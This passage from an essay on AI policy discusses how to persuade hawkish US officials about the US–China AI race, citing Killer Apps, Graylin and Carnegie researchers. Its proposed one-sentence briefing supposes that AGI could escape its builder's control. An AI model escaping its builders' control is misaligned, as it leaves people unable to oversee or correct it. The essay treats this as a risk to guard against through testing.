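Hawkish officials are probably easier to persuade if the speaker begins with what they have right. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition with China real before questioning whether it is a decisive race. Karnofsky recommends CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) as an attempt to convince policymakers that superiority doesn't guarantee security. *Killer Apps* argues that falling behind isn't the real danger for any country. But it is hard to argue against the race story without repeating it. Both *Killer Apps* and Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides open with Putin's remark about ruling the world.

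Accuracy and restraint could also conflict. At present, an accurate account of China's policy makes a race seem less necessary. But if Beijing started a crash programme for AGI, an accurate briefing would have to include it, and that might give American officials their strongest reason yet to race. A speaker who had always described China accurately would at least be more believable when arguing for negotiations.

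Sometimes there is time for only one sentence. When officials in Washington ask who is winning the AI race, Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment answer that artificial intelligence is. This is short and memorable, but it doesn't tell officials what to do. The briefing could instead be cut to:

> AGI could make its builder very powerful or escape its builder's control, so the United States should test its own systems and press China to do the same.

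The short version keeps the recommendation and the danger to the builder but leaves out the description of China. An official who already believes Beijing is racing will probably keep believing it, so this version is safer for people who know something about Chinese policy.
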